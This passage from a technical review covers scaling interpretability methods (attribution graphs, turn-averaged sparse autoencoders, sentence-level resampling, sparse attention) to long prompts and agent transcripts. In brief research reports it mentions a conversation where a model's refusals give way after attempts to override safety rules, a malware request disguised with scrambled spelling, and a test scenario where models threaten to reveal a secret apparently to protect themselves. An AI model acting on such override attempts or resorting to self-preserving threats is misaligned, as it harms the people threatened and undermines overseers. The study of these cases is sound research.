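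In one example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and those features promote "DAG".

An edge between two tokens sums the contributions of all the heads that connect them. The graph therefore has direct edges between all pairs of tokens, which is the largest of the arrangements counted earlier for heads and MLPs. The graph is manageable on a short prompt because few features are active.

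### Computing and storing the graph

Ameisen and colleagues report that about a hundred features are active at each token. With f active features per token, a prompt of n tokens has f·n feature nodes. A feature can affect only features in later layers, at the same token or a later one. There are n(n + 1)/2 pairs of tokens, and in each pair about half of the f² combinations of features have their layers in the right order:

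possible edges ≈ f²·n(n + 1)/4

The table applies this with f = 100. It leaves out the error terms and embeddings, and the last column assumes a full square matrix with a 32-bit number for every pair of features.

| Tokens | Active features | Possible edges | Size of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1,400 | 525,000 | 8 MB |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 2.5 billion | 40 GB |
| 8,192 | 819,200 | 168 billion | 2.7 TB |
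| 100,000 | 10 million | 25 trillion | 400 TB |

Ameisen and colleagues say the number of edges can reach the millions even for short prompts. That fits the formula with slightly more active features. At 200 per token, a fourteen-token prompt would have 2.1 million possible edges.

At fourteen tokens, this graph is about 40 times smaller than the head-level graph for Llama-3-8B. At 8,192 tokens it is larger, with 168 billion edges compared with the head-level graph's 116 billion. This is because nearly all its edges run between tokens, so their number grows with the square of the length even at short lengths.

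Ameisen and colleagues report that the compute needed to build the graph grows linearly with the number of active features. But each backward pass also has to cover a longer prompt. Going from 14 tokens to 8,192 means 585 times as many passes, each over 585 times as many tokens, or about 340,000 times as much work, even before attention starts to dominate each pass.

Storage runs out sooner. A feature can't affect earlier layers or earlier tokens, so about three quarters of the matrix is empty, but storing the possible edges at 8,192 tokens would still take about 670 GB.

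### What the open-source library can handle

Most researchers outside the large companies can make attribution graphs with circuit-tracer, an open-source library. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters. To save memory, the library keeps much of the transcoder on disk until it is needed.

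According to the paper, the number of active features grows linearly with input length, which slows the computation and eventually makes the matrix "prohibitively large". Users can therefore limit how many nodes the library traces back from. The default limit is 7,500 feature nodes in a version 0.5.0 published from a separate copy of the code, according to its PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt reaches that limit at 75 tokens. At 8,192 tokens, the library would keep fewer than one feature per token on average.

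The limit doesn't apply to error terms, and each token has one per layer. In a model with 32 layers, an 8,192-token prompt has 262,144 error terms and 8,192 embeddings. A square matrix that included these and 7,500 features would take 309 GB. Error terms and embeddings have no inputs, so storing only the edges into the features would take about 8 GB.

The same page gives a default batch of 256 backward passes. For a model as wide as Llama-3-8B, the gradients for one batch at 8,192 tokens would take about 17 GB of memory at a single layer, so a user with one GPU would have to run smaller batches.

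Later releases have made longer prompts easier to work with. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, reports memory improvements in version 0.2.0 of the library, and it has added an interface for long prompts. These changes help with the constant factors, but the size of a complete graph still grows with the square of the prompt's length.

### Building only the important part

Ameisen and colleagues also describe a way to avoid computing the full graph on longer prompts:

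1. Trace back from the output tokens to find the nodes that feed them.
2. Estimate how much each node found so far influences the output.
3. Trace back from the most influential nodes that haven't yet been explored.
4. Repeat until the graph has a chosen number of explored nodes.

If the number of explored nodes is fixed, the number of backward passes no longer depends on the prompt's length. The total work then grows only linearly with length, until attention takes up most of the computation in each pass.

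The search can miss part of a mechanism because a node's estimated influence includes only the paths found so far. A feature that acts through many weak intermediate nodes may therefore never reach the front of the queue. Ameisen and colleagues count unexplored nodes as errors, so a researcher can at least see how much of the influence the graph leaves unexplained.

How well this works depends on how widely the computation is spread. A few thousand nodes may be enough if an answer depends on 20 tokens in a transcript of 100,000, but not if it depends on small contributions from most of the transcript. In a 2025 review published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations listed as open questions whether attribution graphs could scale to "thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens" and whether a few positions would dominate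 such graphs.

### Reading the graph

Even a graph that fits in memory may be too large for a person to understand. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating each node's influence on the output through all paths. They take the absolute value of every edge weight and divide by the total for the edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming shares sum to one. If A is the matrix of these shares, the matrix of total influence is:

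B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, and each power of A adds paths that are one edge longer. Suppose an output gets 75% of its input from feature P and 25% from feature Q. If feature R supplies half of P's input and all of Q's, R's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

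More pruning makes the graph easier to read but leaves more out. The table shows results for one acronym prompt. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Influence threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

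If pruning shrank the graph by the usual ratios at 8,192 tokens, about 82,000 nodes and 336 million edges would remain. Ameisen and colleagues say these ratios are sensitive to prompt length, so the actual numbers could be very different.

Keeping enough nodes to account for a fixed share of the total influence may keep too many on long prompts. Suppose a head puts half its attention on one relevant token and spreads the other half evenly over the rest, and each token influences the output in proportion to its attention weight. To reach 80% of the influence, the graph has to include the relevant token and 60% of the others. That is about 8 other tokens in a 14-token prompt but 4,915 in an 8,192-token prompt, although the head is doing the same thing in both. Dropping every node whose individual share of the influence is below a fixed cutoff would avoid this, but could lose an effect that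 really is spread over many tokens.

After pruning, researchers still have to work out what each feature represents and group similar ones by hand. They can also run into error terms, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one graph, the prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the source of the model's refusal. They attribute this to the prompt being unlike typical text. Logs and tool outputs could cause the same problem if the transcoder's training data contained few of them.

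### Why the model looked where it did

Fixing the attention weights makes the edges exact, but the graph then can't show why a head attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph shows that the completion came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the head attended there because the word before it, "Aunt", matched the current word.

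They found a more serious case in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at the tokens after "(B)" in the question, but it did not show the important step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Researchers studying a long transcript often want to explain why the model used one piece of earlier text rather than another. If an agent repeats an outdated file path from an early message after a later message corrects it, the graph could show that the path came from the early message but not why the model used it instead of the correction.

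An attention score can be divided among pairs of features, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends to. With a hundred active features at each, one head's score for a single pair of tokens can involve up to 10,000 feature pairs. Explaining why a head at the end of an 8,192-token prompt attended to one token over all the others could involve 82 million. Ameisen and colleagues recognised this quadratic growth and suggested replacing attention layers with sparser components.

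In 2026, Neuronpedia launched a graph generator from the research group OpenMOSS that includes QK tracing, which attributes attention scores to features at the query and key tokens. QK tracing addresses a gap in the explanation but gives researchers more to compute and read.

### Answers of more than one token

An attribution graph explains the prediction of one next token. By default, circuit-tracer traces back from the ten most likely tokens, or from fewer if they already account for 95% of the probability. The user can choose a different target, such as the difference between two logits. But an agent may need a paragraph of reasoning and a tool call to express one decision, and each token of that text is a separate prediction.

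Suppose an agent writes "I'll delete the old logs" and then calls a tool with the command "rm". The graph for "rm" may lead back to "delete" and stop there, because "delete" is now part of the input and its embedding has no incoming edges. To learn why the agent wrote "delete", the researcher needs a second graph, which may lead back to other words the agent wrote earlier.

These graphs share much of their computation. Later tokens don't change what the model computes at earlier ones, so an edge between two features at earlier tokens has the same weight in every graph. A researcher with the full graph for a transcript could explain another token in it by adding only that token's output nodes and the edges into them. Computing 500 graphs would therefore take much less than 500 times the compute needed for one.

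Reading the graphs would not get easier in the same way. Pruning starts from a particular output, so each token has its own pruned graph. If each graph had 55 nodes, as in the acronym example, the graphs for a 500-token answer would contain up to 27,500 nodes, though many would recur. The reduction in work is also smaller if the researcher builds only the important part of each graph, because searches from different tokens explore different nodes.

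*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a coarser graph, whose nodes are the tokens of the prompt and the answer. According to the paper, methods that trace each generated token directly to the prompt ignore how generated tokens influence one another. This influence is especially important when a model writes out intermediate steps before answering.

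A graph of this kind has at most n(n − 1)/2 edges, or about 34 million for 8,192 tokens, which is 5,000 times fewer than the feature graph. Both are called "attribution graphs", but this one shows which tokens mattered, not which components or features used them. It could help a researcher choose a few tokens to study with their own feature graphs.

### Transcripts that don't line up

Counterfactual prompts are still useful with attribution graphs, because the graphs show only active features and sometimes the important fact is that a feature was inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has features for being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

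Making such a pair from two agent transcripts is much harder. Suppose a software test returns "passed" in one run and "failed" in another. The first agent reports that it has finished, while the second opens a file and starts editing. After the test result, the two transcripts have no corresponding tokens.

The researcher could keep the first transcript and change only "passed" to "failed". The tokens would line up if both words have the same number of tokens, but the agent's later messages would contradict the test result. The graph would describe how the model processes a text it would probably never have produced. It is safer to end both transcripts immediately after the result and compare the next prediction. This isolates the result's effect on one decision, but does not show its effect on the agent's later actions.

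Averaging over many runs is even harder because agents call tools in different orders and different numbers of times. A schema with a fixed order can't represent the different orders. If one run tests the code twice and another tests it nine times, it isn't clear which tests correspond. Matching them by number would pair the first two tests in each run, but the last test in each run, just before the agent stops, may have more in common.

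Features offer a way to average without matching tokens, because a given feature is the same unit in every transcript. Ameisen and colleagues calculate an average connection between features i and j:

average weight = V(i,j) · mean(a(i)·a(j)) / mean(a(j))

V(i,j) is the fixed strength of the connection through the residual stream, and the means are over tokens in a large dataset. Two features that are never active together get a weight of zero. But the formula covers only effects within a token, not information that attention carries from one token to another. An average over transcripts would therefore leave out the path from a tool's output to the agent's next message.

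The alternative is to build a graph for each transcript and merge them. Lindsey and colleagues describe an attribution graph as a record of one run of the model, so it can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They leave merging graphs to future work, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to combine circuits from different inputs into one account of a task.

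Matching features by identity wouldn't be enough to merge graphs, even on short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. A researcher would have to decide which features to treat as the same before merging the graphs, and for now that is mostly manual work.

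## What is gained and lost by grouping tokens into turns or sentences?

At the average lengths in the main datasets discussed here, a transcript of 8,192 tokens contains about 49 conversation turns or 280 sentences. A graph with one set of nodes per turn or sentence is therefore far smaller than one with a set per token. The text already contains turn and sentence boundaries, so a researcher can group a single transcript without a schema or a matching prompt. The disadvantage is that all the tokens in a group become one position again.

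### Features for a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, grouped tokens before learning the features. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation at one token. Theirs rebuilds the average activation over a turn, meaning one message from the user or the model:

x̄ = (1/|T|) · Σ (over t in T) x(t)

Here x(t) is the residual stream at token t, and |T| is the number of tokens in the turn. The average is a vector of the same size as x(t), so existing training code works without changes. Each turn gets about 128 active features from a dictionary of 32,768, regardless of the turn's length.

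Der and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba, and about 1.58 million turns from real chatbot conversations. The turns contain 266 million tokens in total, about 168 per turn. An earlier paper, *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), also trained an autoencoder on averaged activations, but it used GPT-2 Medium and only 256 features.

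Averaging favours properties present at many tokens. Suppose a feature for a rare word activates at 10 on one token in a 168-token turn, while a feature for a friendly tone activates at 1 on every token. The rare word contributes 10/168, or about 0.06, to the average, and the tone contributes 1. An autoencoder that can use only a few features to rebuild the average will do better by learning the tone. Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones.

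In one example, a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to this kind of puzzle and one for confidently stated numerical errors. The strongest per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, not the mistake.

Averaging over a turn can also remove a detail that matters. If one line in a long tool output reports a failed test, a feature that is active only on "failed" almost vanishes from the average. Attention may copy the information to later tokens in the turn, but this isn't guaranteed. Der and colleagues also cite earlier findings that models store summary information about a sentence at its full stop, but a plain average gives that token no extra weight.

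### Keeping some of the token detail

A nested autoencoder learns both kinds of feature in one dictionary. The whole dictionary has to rebuild the activation at each token, and the first half also has to rebuild the turn's average by itself:

loss = Σ (over t) ‖x(t) − rebuilt x(t)‖² + ‖x̄ − x̄ rebuilt from the first half‖²

Der and colleagues measured the squared error as a share of the activation's squared size. An autoencoder that always returned zero would score 1.

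| Autoencoder | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Two separate autoencoders | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The turn-averaged autoencoder does worse on single tokens than returning zero would, so a researcher can't use it to look inside a turn. The nested autoencoder comes close to the best score in both columns.

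The last row is for a pair of autoencoders, one trained on the average and the other on each token's deviation from it. This design doesn't suit attribution because removing a turn-level feature shifts every token by the same vector, which leaves the deviations, and therefore the token-level features, unchanged.

Other researchers changed what the autoencoder has to predict. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares rebuilding the average of a chunk of text with predicting the neighbouring chunk. It blocks attention between chunks during training, so a chunk's features can't reflect earlier text. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) instead trains one set of features per reasoning step to reproduce the step's actual tokens, given the text before it. This training rewards features that preserve specific words, which an average would lose.

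### Edges between turns

In the turn-level graph, a node is a feature at one turn and one layer. Der and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for four layers of the model and gave the edge from feature A to feature B this weight:

W(A → B) = (1/|T_A|) · Σ (over t in T_A) a(t) · (d · g(t))

T_A is the turn that contains A, a(t) is A's activation at token t, and d is A's direction in the residual stream. The gradient g(t) is the rate at which B's input, averaged over B's turn, changes with the residual stream at t. A turn-averaged feature has the same activation at every token in its turn, so its weight is that activation times the average of d · g(t).

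Suppose A's turn has four tokens, and d · g(t) is 0.8 at the first and zero at the others. The average is 0.2, so an activation of 3 gives a weight of 0.6. A reader of the graph can't tell that the whole effect came from the first token. If the second token had a value of −0.8, the two effects would cancel and the weight would be zero.

The weights also don't depend on the length of either turn. Der and colleagues chose this because turn-averaged activations don't depend on length either. But a feature in a 400-token turn can act on the output through many more tokens than one in a 10-token turn, and the weights don't reflect this.

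### How much smaller the graph becomes

With L layers, k active features per layer and u units (tokens or turns), the graph has:

- u · L · k feature nodes
- L(L − 1)/2 · u(u + 1)/2 · k² possible edges between features

In an example from Der and colleagues, a 250-token conversation with ten turns has about 128,000 nodes at four layers when split by token, and about 5,000 when grouped by turn. The table adds edge counts and two longer conversations, both with 168 tokens per turn.

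| Conversation | Nodes by token | Nodes by turn | Possible edges by token | Possible edges by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns, 250 tokens | 128,000 | 5,120 | 3.1 billion | 5.4 million |
| 10 turns, 1,680 tokens | 860,160 | 5,120 | 139 billion | 5.4 million |
| 200 turns, 33,600 tokens | 17.2 million | 102,400 | 55 trillion | 2.0 billion |

Grouping tokens by turn reduces the number of possible edges in the ten-turn graph by a factor of 570 when the turns are short, and by about 26,000 when they are of average length. But the number of edges still grows with the square of the number of turns, so an agent transcript with hundreds of short tool calls would produce a large graph.

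We can check the formula against a graph that Der and colleagues built for a real 14-turn conversation. The 14 turns form 105 pairs, counting each turn paired with itself, and the four layers form 6 pairs. The formula therefore gives about 10.3 million possible edges (6 × 105 × 128²), while Der and colleagues report 10.4 million. They also report 7,239 nodes, 71 more than the formula gives. One error term per turn and layer (56), one embedding per turn (14) and a single output node would account for the extra 71.

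They then pruned the graph with the default thresholds from Ameisen and colleagues, which removed 82% of the nodes and 99% of the edges, leaving about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. In token-level graphs, pruning usually removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

Grouping reduces computing time much less than it reduces the number of edges. If building the graph takes one backward pass per target feature, as it does at token level, the 250-token conversation needs about 1/25 as many passes, but each pass still covers every token.

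### What the features describe and what they miss

Der and colleagues compared the three kinds of feature on 2,000 turns that the autoencoders had not seen in training. The per-token and nested autoencoders produce activations at every token, so the researchers pooled these over each turn, by sum or maximum, and kept the top 128 features. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, then judged the features from short written descriptions.

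One test measured how well the features identify a text. The judge saw the feature descriptions for one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. The other measured coverage. Claude summarised each turn in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and intent, and the judge chose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely.

| Features | Right text out of ten | Average share of coverage comparisons won |
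|---|---|---|
| Per-token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Per-token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

Per-token features are better at identifying a text because they often respond to specific words, while turn-averaged features give a fuller description of it. The 87.9% win rate for turn-averaged features includes easy wins over the two nested lists. They won 79.7% of direct comparisons with max-pooled per-token features.

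The coverage result depends on how the judge is set up. When Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to get structured output, turn-averaged features won 49.1% of comparisons, which is about chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, they won 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. The main results report a win rate of 87.9%, but an appendix reports 83.1% for the same set-up.

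A separate measure, calculated without the judge, compares embeddings of the summary fields and the feature descriptions. Turn-averaged features again scored highest at 0.663, but the scores were close, with nested features (sum) at 0.658 and per-token features (maximum) at 0.617.

All these tests depend on how Claude described the features. For turn-averaged features, Claude saw whole turns with a single activation value, but for the others it saw individual tokens with their own values. Some of the difference in coverage may therefore come from the descriptions. The 24 fields also describe properties of a whole turn, which averaging preserves.

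### Do the edges predict interventions?

To test the edge weights, Der and colleagues took 300 conversations, 100 each with two, four and six turns. For the 40 highest-weighted edges in each graph, they added a vector of length 1 at every token of the source feature's turn, in that feature's direction, and measured the change in the target feature's input. With three kinds of feature, this made 36,000 interventions.

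The direction of the change matched the sign of the edge in nearly every case. The size of the change correlated with the edge weight, but less closely for turn-averaged features than for the others. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation, and nested features had the highest linear correlation. The correlations weakened as conversations got longer, which Der and colleagues attribute to effects that a gradient estimate leaves out.

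The test may also understate how accurate the gradient is. The edge weight includes the feature's activation and divides by the length of its turn, but the intervention does neither. If the gradient were perfect, the measured change for a turn-averaged feature would be:

change = W · |T_A| / activation

Two edges with the same weight can produce different measured changes. If both weights are 1, an edge whose source has an activation of 10 in a 20-token turn produces a change of 2, while an edge whose source has an activation of 5 in a 200-token turn produces a change of 40. The correlation would be imperfect even though both estimates are exact. Longer conversations can contain turns of more varied lengths, so this mismatch might also explain part of the decline. Dividing each measured change by the turn's length and multiplying it by the source's activation would remove the mismatch.

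Der and colleagues also calculated two scores for how much of the model's computation the features explain. One is completeness, which Ameisen and colleagues use for token-level graphs. The other is replacement, the share of the paths from the embeddings to the output that pass only through features. At all three conversation lengths, nested features scored highest on both, while turn-averaged features scored lowest despite giving the fullest descriptions of a turn.

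Both scores rose with the number of turns, but Der and colleagues leave the reason open. Six turns is still short compared with an agent transcript. Autoencoders trained only on the model's messages had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages, so autoencoders trained on both might also do badly on tool outputs.

### The missing token-level comparison

All these graphs pooled the per-token features by turn, with one node per feature, turn and layer, and effects averaged over the tokens. The experiments therefore compare two ways of getting turn-level nodes, by averaging before learning the features or by pooling token features afterwards. Nobody built a full token-level graph for the same conversations, so the results don't show which parts of a mechanism disappear when tokens are grouped.

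That comparison would be feasible for short conversations. A researcher could build both graphs, add up the token-level edges within each pair of turns, and check whether the strongest edges agree. Any large effects that cancelled within a turn would appear in the token-level graph.

### Two case studies

In the first case study, Der and colleagues tried to find which part of a system prompt a model was using. They wrote a prompt of twelve paragraphs, each with a different instruction, and treated each paragraph as a turn. They then used eight questions, each designed to target one paragraph. For example, a multiplication problem targeted the instruction to show the working in mathematics.

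The target paragraph's share of the attribution that came from the system prompt was higher under each of the eight questions than under a neutral question, for all three kinds of feature. The increases were small, averaging 0.74 percentage points for turn-averaged features, 0.79 for per-token features and 0.80 for nested features.

With turn-averaged features, the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. That is less than the 8.3% it would have if all twelve paragraphs had equal shares, and much less than the 20.2% for the paragraph with the assistant's name under the neutral question. A researcher using only the raw shares would therefore pick the wrong paragraph, and needs the neutral question for comparison to see the effect. Der and colleagues report the change only for the target paragraph, so another paragraph may have gained more.

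The other case study is the 14-turn conversation, in which the model first refuses the user's requests, later complies, and ends by producing repetitive text. Starting from the repetitive text, Der and colleagues followed the strongest edges back by hand and grouped similar features. The path led to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for dangerous topics and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. The graph with pooled per-token features led to unrelated features, such as one for the JSON data format.

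This chain is easy to read, but it comes from one conversation, and Der and colleagues don't report removing its features to see whether the repetition stopped. They attribute the poor per-token result to the lack of a feature for attempts to override safety rules, but their per-token autoencoder for a different layer learned several such features. This graph may lack one because of the choice of layers or the rule for selecting 128 features per turn, not because per-token training can't find it.

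### Sentences in a reasoning trace

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reasoning trace of several thousand tokens can be a single turn. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) divided such traces into sentences, using 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems. The average trace had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, which gives about 10,300 pairs of sentences but 8.9 million pairs of tokens.

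Their main method was to regenerate the rest of the trace 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it, then compare the final answers. From the second group, they used only continuations in which the replacement sentence had a different meaning. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answer more than sentences that carried out calculations.

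In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first gives the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer falls until the thirteenth sentence, where it decides to convert the number to decimal first. Making the model answer immediately after that sentence would not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model doesn't calculate the correct answer, 19, until later.

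Resampling measures a sentence's total effect, including its effect through later sentences. To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text of the trace fixed and blocked attention to one sentence in every head and layer. They measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This takes one extra pass per sentence to measure its effects on all later sentences, whereas resampling every sentence in an average trace would take 14,400 continuations.

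The two methods agree only loosely, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 between their scores for pairs of sentences, or 0.34 for pairs fewer than five sentences apart. They should differ somewhat because one measures total effects and the other direct effects. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that blocking attention creates conditions that never occur in the model's normal use.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) labelled which steps in a trace build on which earlier ones, first by hand and then with language models. On competition mathematics, the attention-blocking scores predicted these links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. The model may not use the steps that a reader would expect, or the scores may mostly reflect how close two steps are.

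### Effects that one sentence doesn't contain

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model soon writes the same thing again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the trace. They applied this to a test scenario in which models threaten to reveal someone's secret, apparently to protect themselves. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how often the model made the threat. Sentences that stated a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects.

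The effect of changing a sentence also depended on where the replacement came from. Handwritten replacements and sentences taken from other traces had effects close to zero, while replacements the model generated at the same point had much larger effects. Blocking attention and inserting handwritten text both create inputs the model would be unlikely to produce, so a weak effect from either is poor evidence that a sentence doesn't matter.

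Sometimes even a sentence is too small a unit. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then moved part of its reasoning to the same question without the hint. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. A graph that keeps only strong links between sentences could miss such gradual influence.

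### Why these links are not circuits

In the binary-digits trace, Bogdan and colleagues found that a decision to check the wrong answer affects a later sentence that points out the conflict, which then affects the explanation of the mistake. They call this a tentative circuit, but its nodes are sentences rather than components or features of the model. Blocking a sentence in every head and layer at once shows that later text depends on it, but not which heads carried the information or how they processed it.

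Bogdan and colleagues looked for individual heads by averaging each head's attention over the tokens in every pair of sentences. They found "receiver heads", whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences. Ablating 512 of these heads, more than a quarter of the model's total, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while ablating the same number of other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. This suggests that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but it doesn't show which heads are responsible for which links between sentences.

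Other dependency graphs have the same limit. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an agent's answer back through earlier turns by scoring their sentences and summing the scores for each turn. If an important turn is one of the model's own messages, the method traces that message back in the same way. This can recover a fact that came from a tool's output but reached the answer through the model's summary. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* presents its graph as an abstraction of how influence spreads through the text, not as an interpretation of the model's internal computation.

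Knowing which sentences matter can tell a researcher where to look for a circuit, but it doesn't identify the circuit. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied written-out addition in Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Blocking attention to steps that use a carried digit changed the model's predictions more after later stages of training, although at one stage its accuracy had not improved to match. Simple classifiers could also identify the carried digits from the model's activations. But when Dalton replaced the activations just before a calculation with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model didn't give the expected answer in any of 64 trials.

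## Can a search keep every position and still be affordable?

Grouping tokens by turn or sentence shrinks the graph but hides differences between the tokens in each group. A search can instead keep the tokens separate and shrink the graph in other places, since a position-aware graph has n·E₀ edges within positions and 3A·n(n + 1)/2 edges between them.

The table gives calculated figures for what different cuts would leave, given a model with the shape of Llama-3-8B and a prompt of 8,192 tokens. A link here is one head's connection from a token to itself or an earlier token, and each link accounts for three cross-position edges (query, key and value).

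| What the search keeps | Within-position edges | Cross-position edges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13.0 billion | 103 billion | 116 billion |
| Links inside overlapping 512-token windows | 13.0 billion | 9.5 billion | 22.5 billion |
| 0.4% of all links | 13.0 billion | 0.4 billion | 13.5 billion |
| Whole layers instead of heads and MLPs | 0.5 million | 1.1 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 200 chosen tokens | 0.3 billion | 0.06 billion | 0.4 billion |

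Removing the edges between positions eliminates most of the graph, but 13 billion within-position edges remain because every token still has its own copy of the pooled graph. To reduce that number further, a researcher has to use coarser components or search fewer tokens.

### Training the model to use fewer links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, changed the model instead of the search. Ordinary attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so every link carries some information. They added a gate g to each link:

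output at t = W · Σ (over s ≤ t) g(t,s) · a(t,s) · v(s)

The gate is 1 with a probability that depends on how well the query at t matches the key at s, and 0 otherwise. Further training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss at a chosen target. If the loss rises above the target, the training procedure puts less weight on closing gates.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
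|---|---|---|
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of the target. When the loss rises by 0.02, the model typically gives the correct next token about 2% less probability, and when it rises by 0.04, about 4% less.

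A head has 2,080 possible links in a 64-token sequence, so keeping 0.22% leaves about five. At most five tokens then receive anything from that head. Its output is zero at every other token, so the researcher can also drop its outgoing within-position edges there. This helps less on longer prompts. If 0.44% of links remain in a 512-token sequence, an average head has about 580, or more than one per token. Even if the share stays constant, the number of links grows with the square of the length.

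To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues patched each head or link separately, ranked them by effect, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. On a task of copying a sequence of letters, the altered GPT-2 needed 9 heads and the original needed 61. On IOI, Greater-Than, and two harder tasks for OLMo, the altered models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For each model, they tried two kinds of ablation and reported the one that gave the smaller circuit.

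Fewer links also make attribution graphs easier to explain, because an edge between features at two tokens normally combines the contributions of many attention heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the altered GPT-2 account for 80% of the influence from the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Finding which heads contribute to each edge took minutes per graph instead of hours, because a closed gate contributes nothing.

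However, these circuits belong to the altered model and are weak evidence about how the original works. On IOI and Greater-Than, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. Each altered head's open links overlapped by 5–10% with the strongest links of the same head in the original, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues consider these differences an expected result of reorganising the computation, and they did not aim to preserve the original circuit. A developer who deploys the altered model could still rely on its circuits.

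The circuit experiments also used short prompts; one of the longer IOI examples has 55 words. Draye and colleagues ran a preliminary test at 8,192 tokens but didn't trace any circuits at that length. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to keep about 0.4% of its links, and it found a fact hidden in a long text 91.9% of the time, compared with 91.8% for a version with ordinary attention.

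### Selecting links without retraining

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for links that are unnecessary on a given prompt. Its algorithm divides the prompt into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and keeps k earlier blocks for each block of queries.

Suppose the prompt has 32,768 tokens, or 1,024 blocks, and k is 4. For the last block, the algorithm splits the prompt into four stretches of 256 blocks and cuts each in half. It compares the last block's queries with the keys in one block from each of the eight halves, keeps the four halves that match best, and cuts those in half. After eight rounds, four single blocks remain. This takes 64 comparisons instead of 1,024. For a fixed k, running time grows as n·log n and memory linearly with n.

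The algorithm is fast because it judges a whole stretch by one block. If a stretch begins with filler and the relevant sentence is in the middle, the algorithm can discard that sentence in the first round.

To choose k, Rosser and colleagues search for the smallest value at which the model still generates the same two tokens. They tested two small models:

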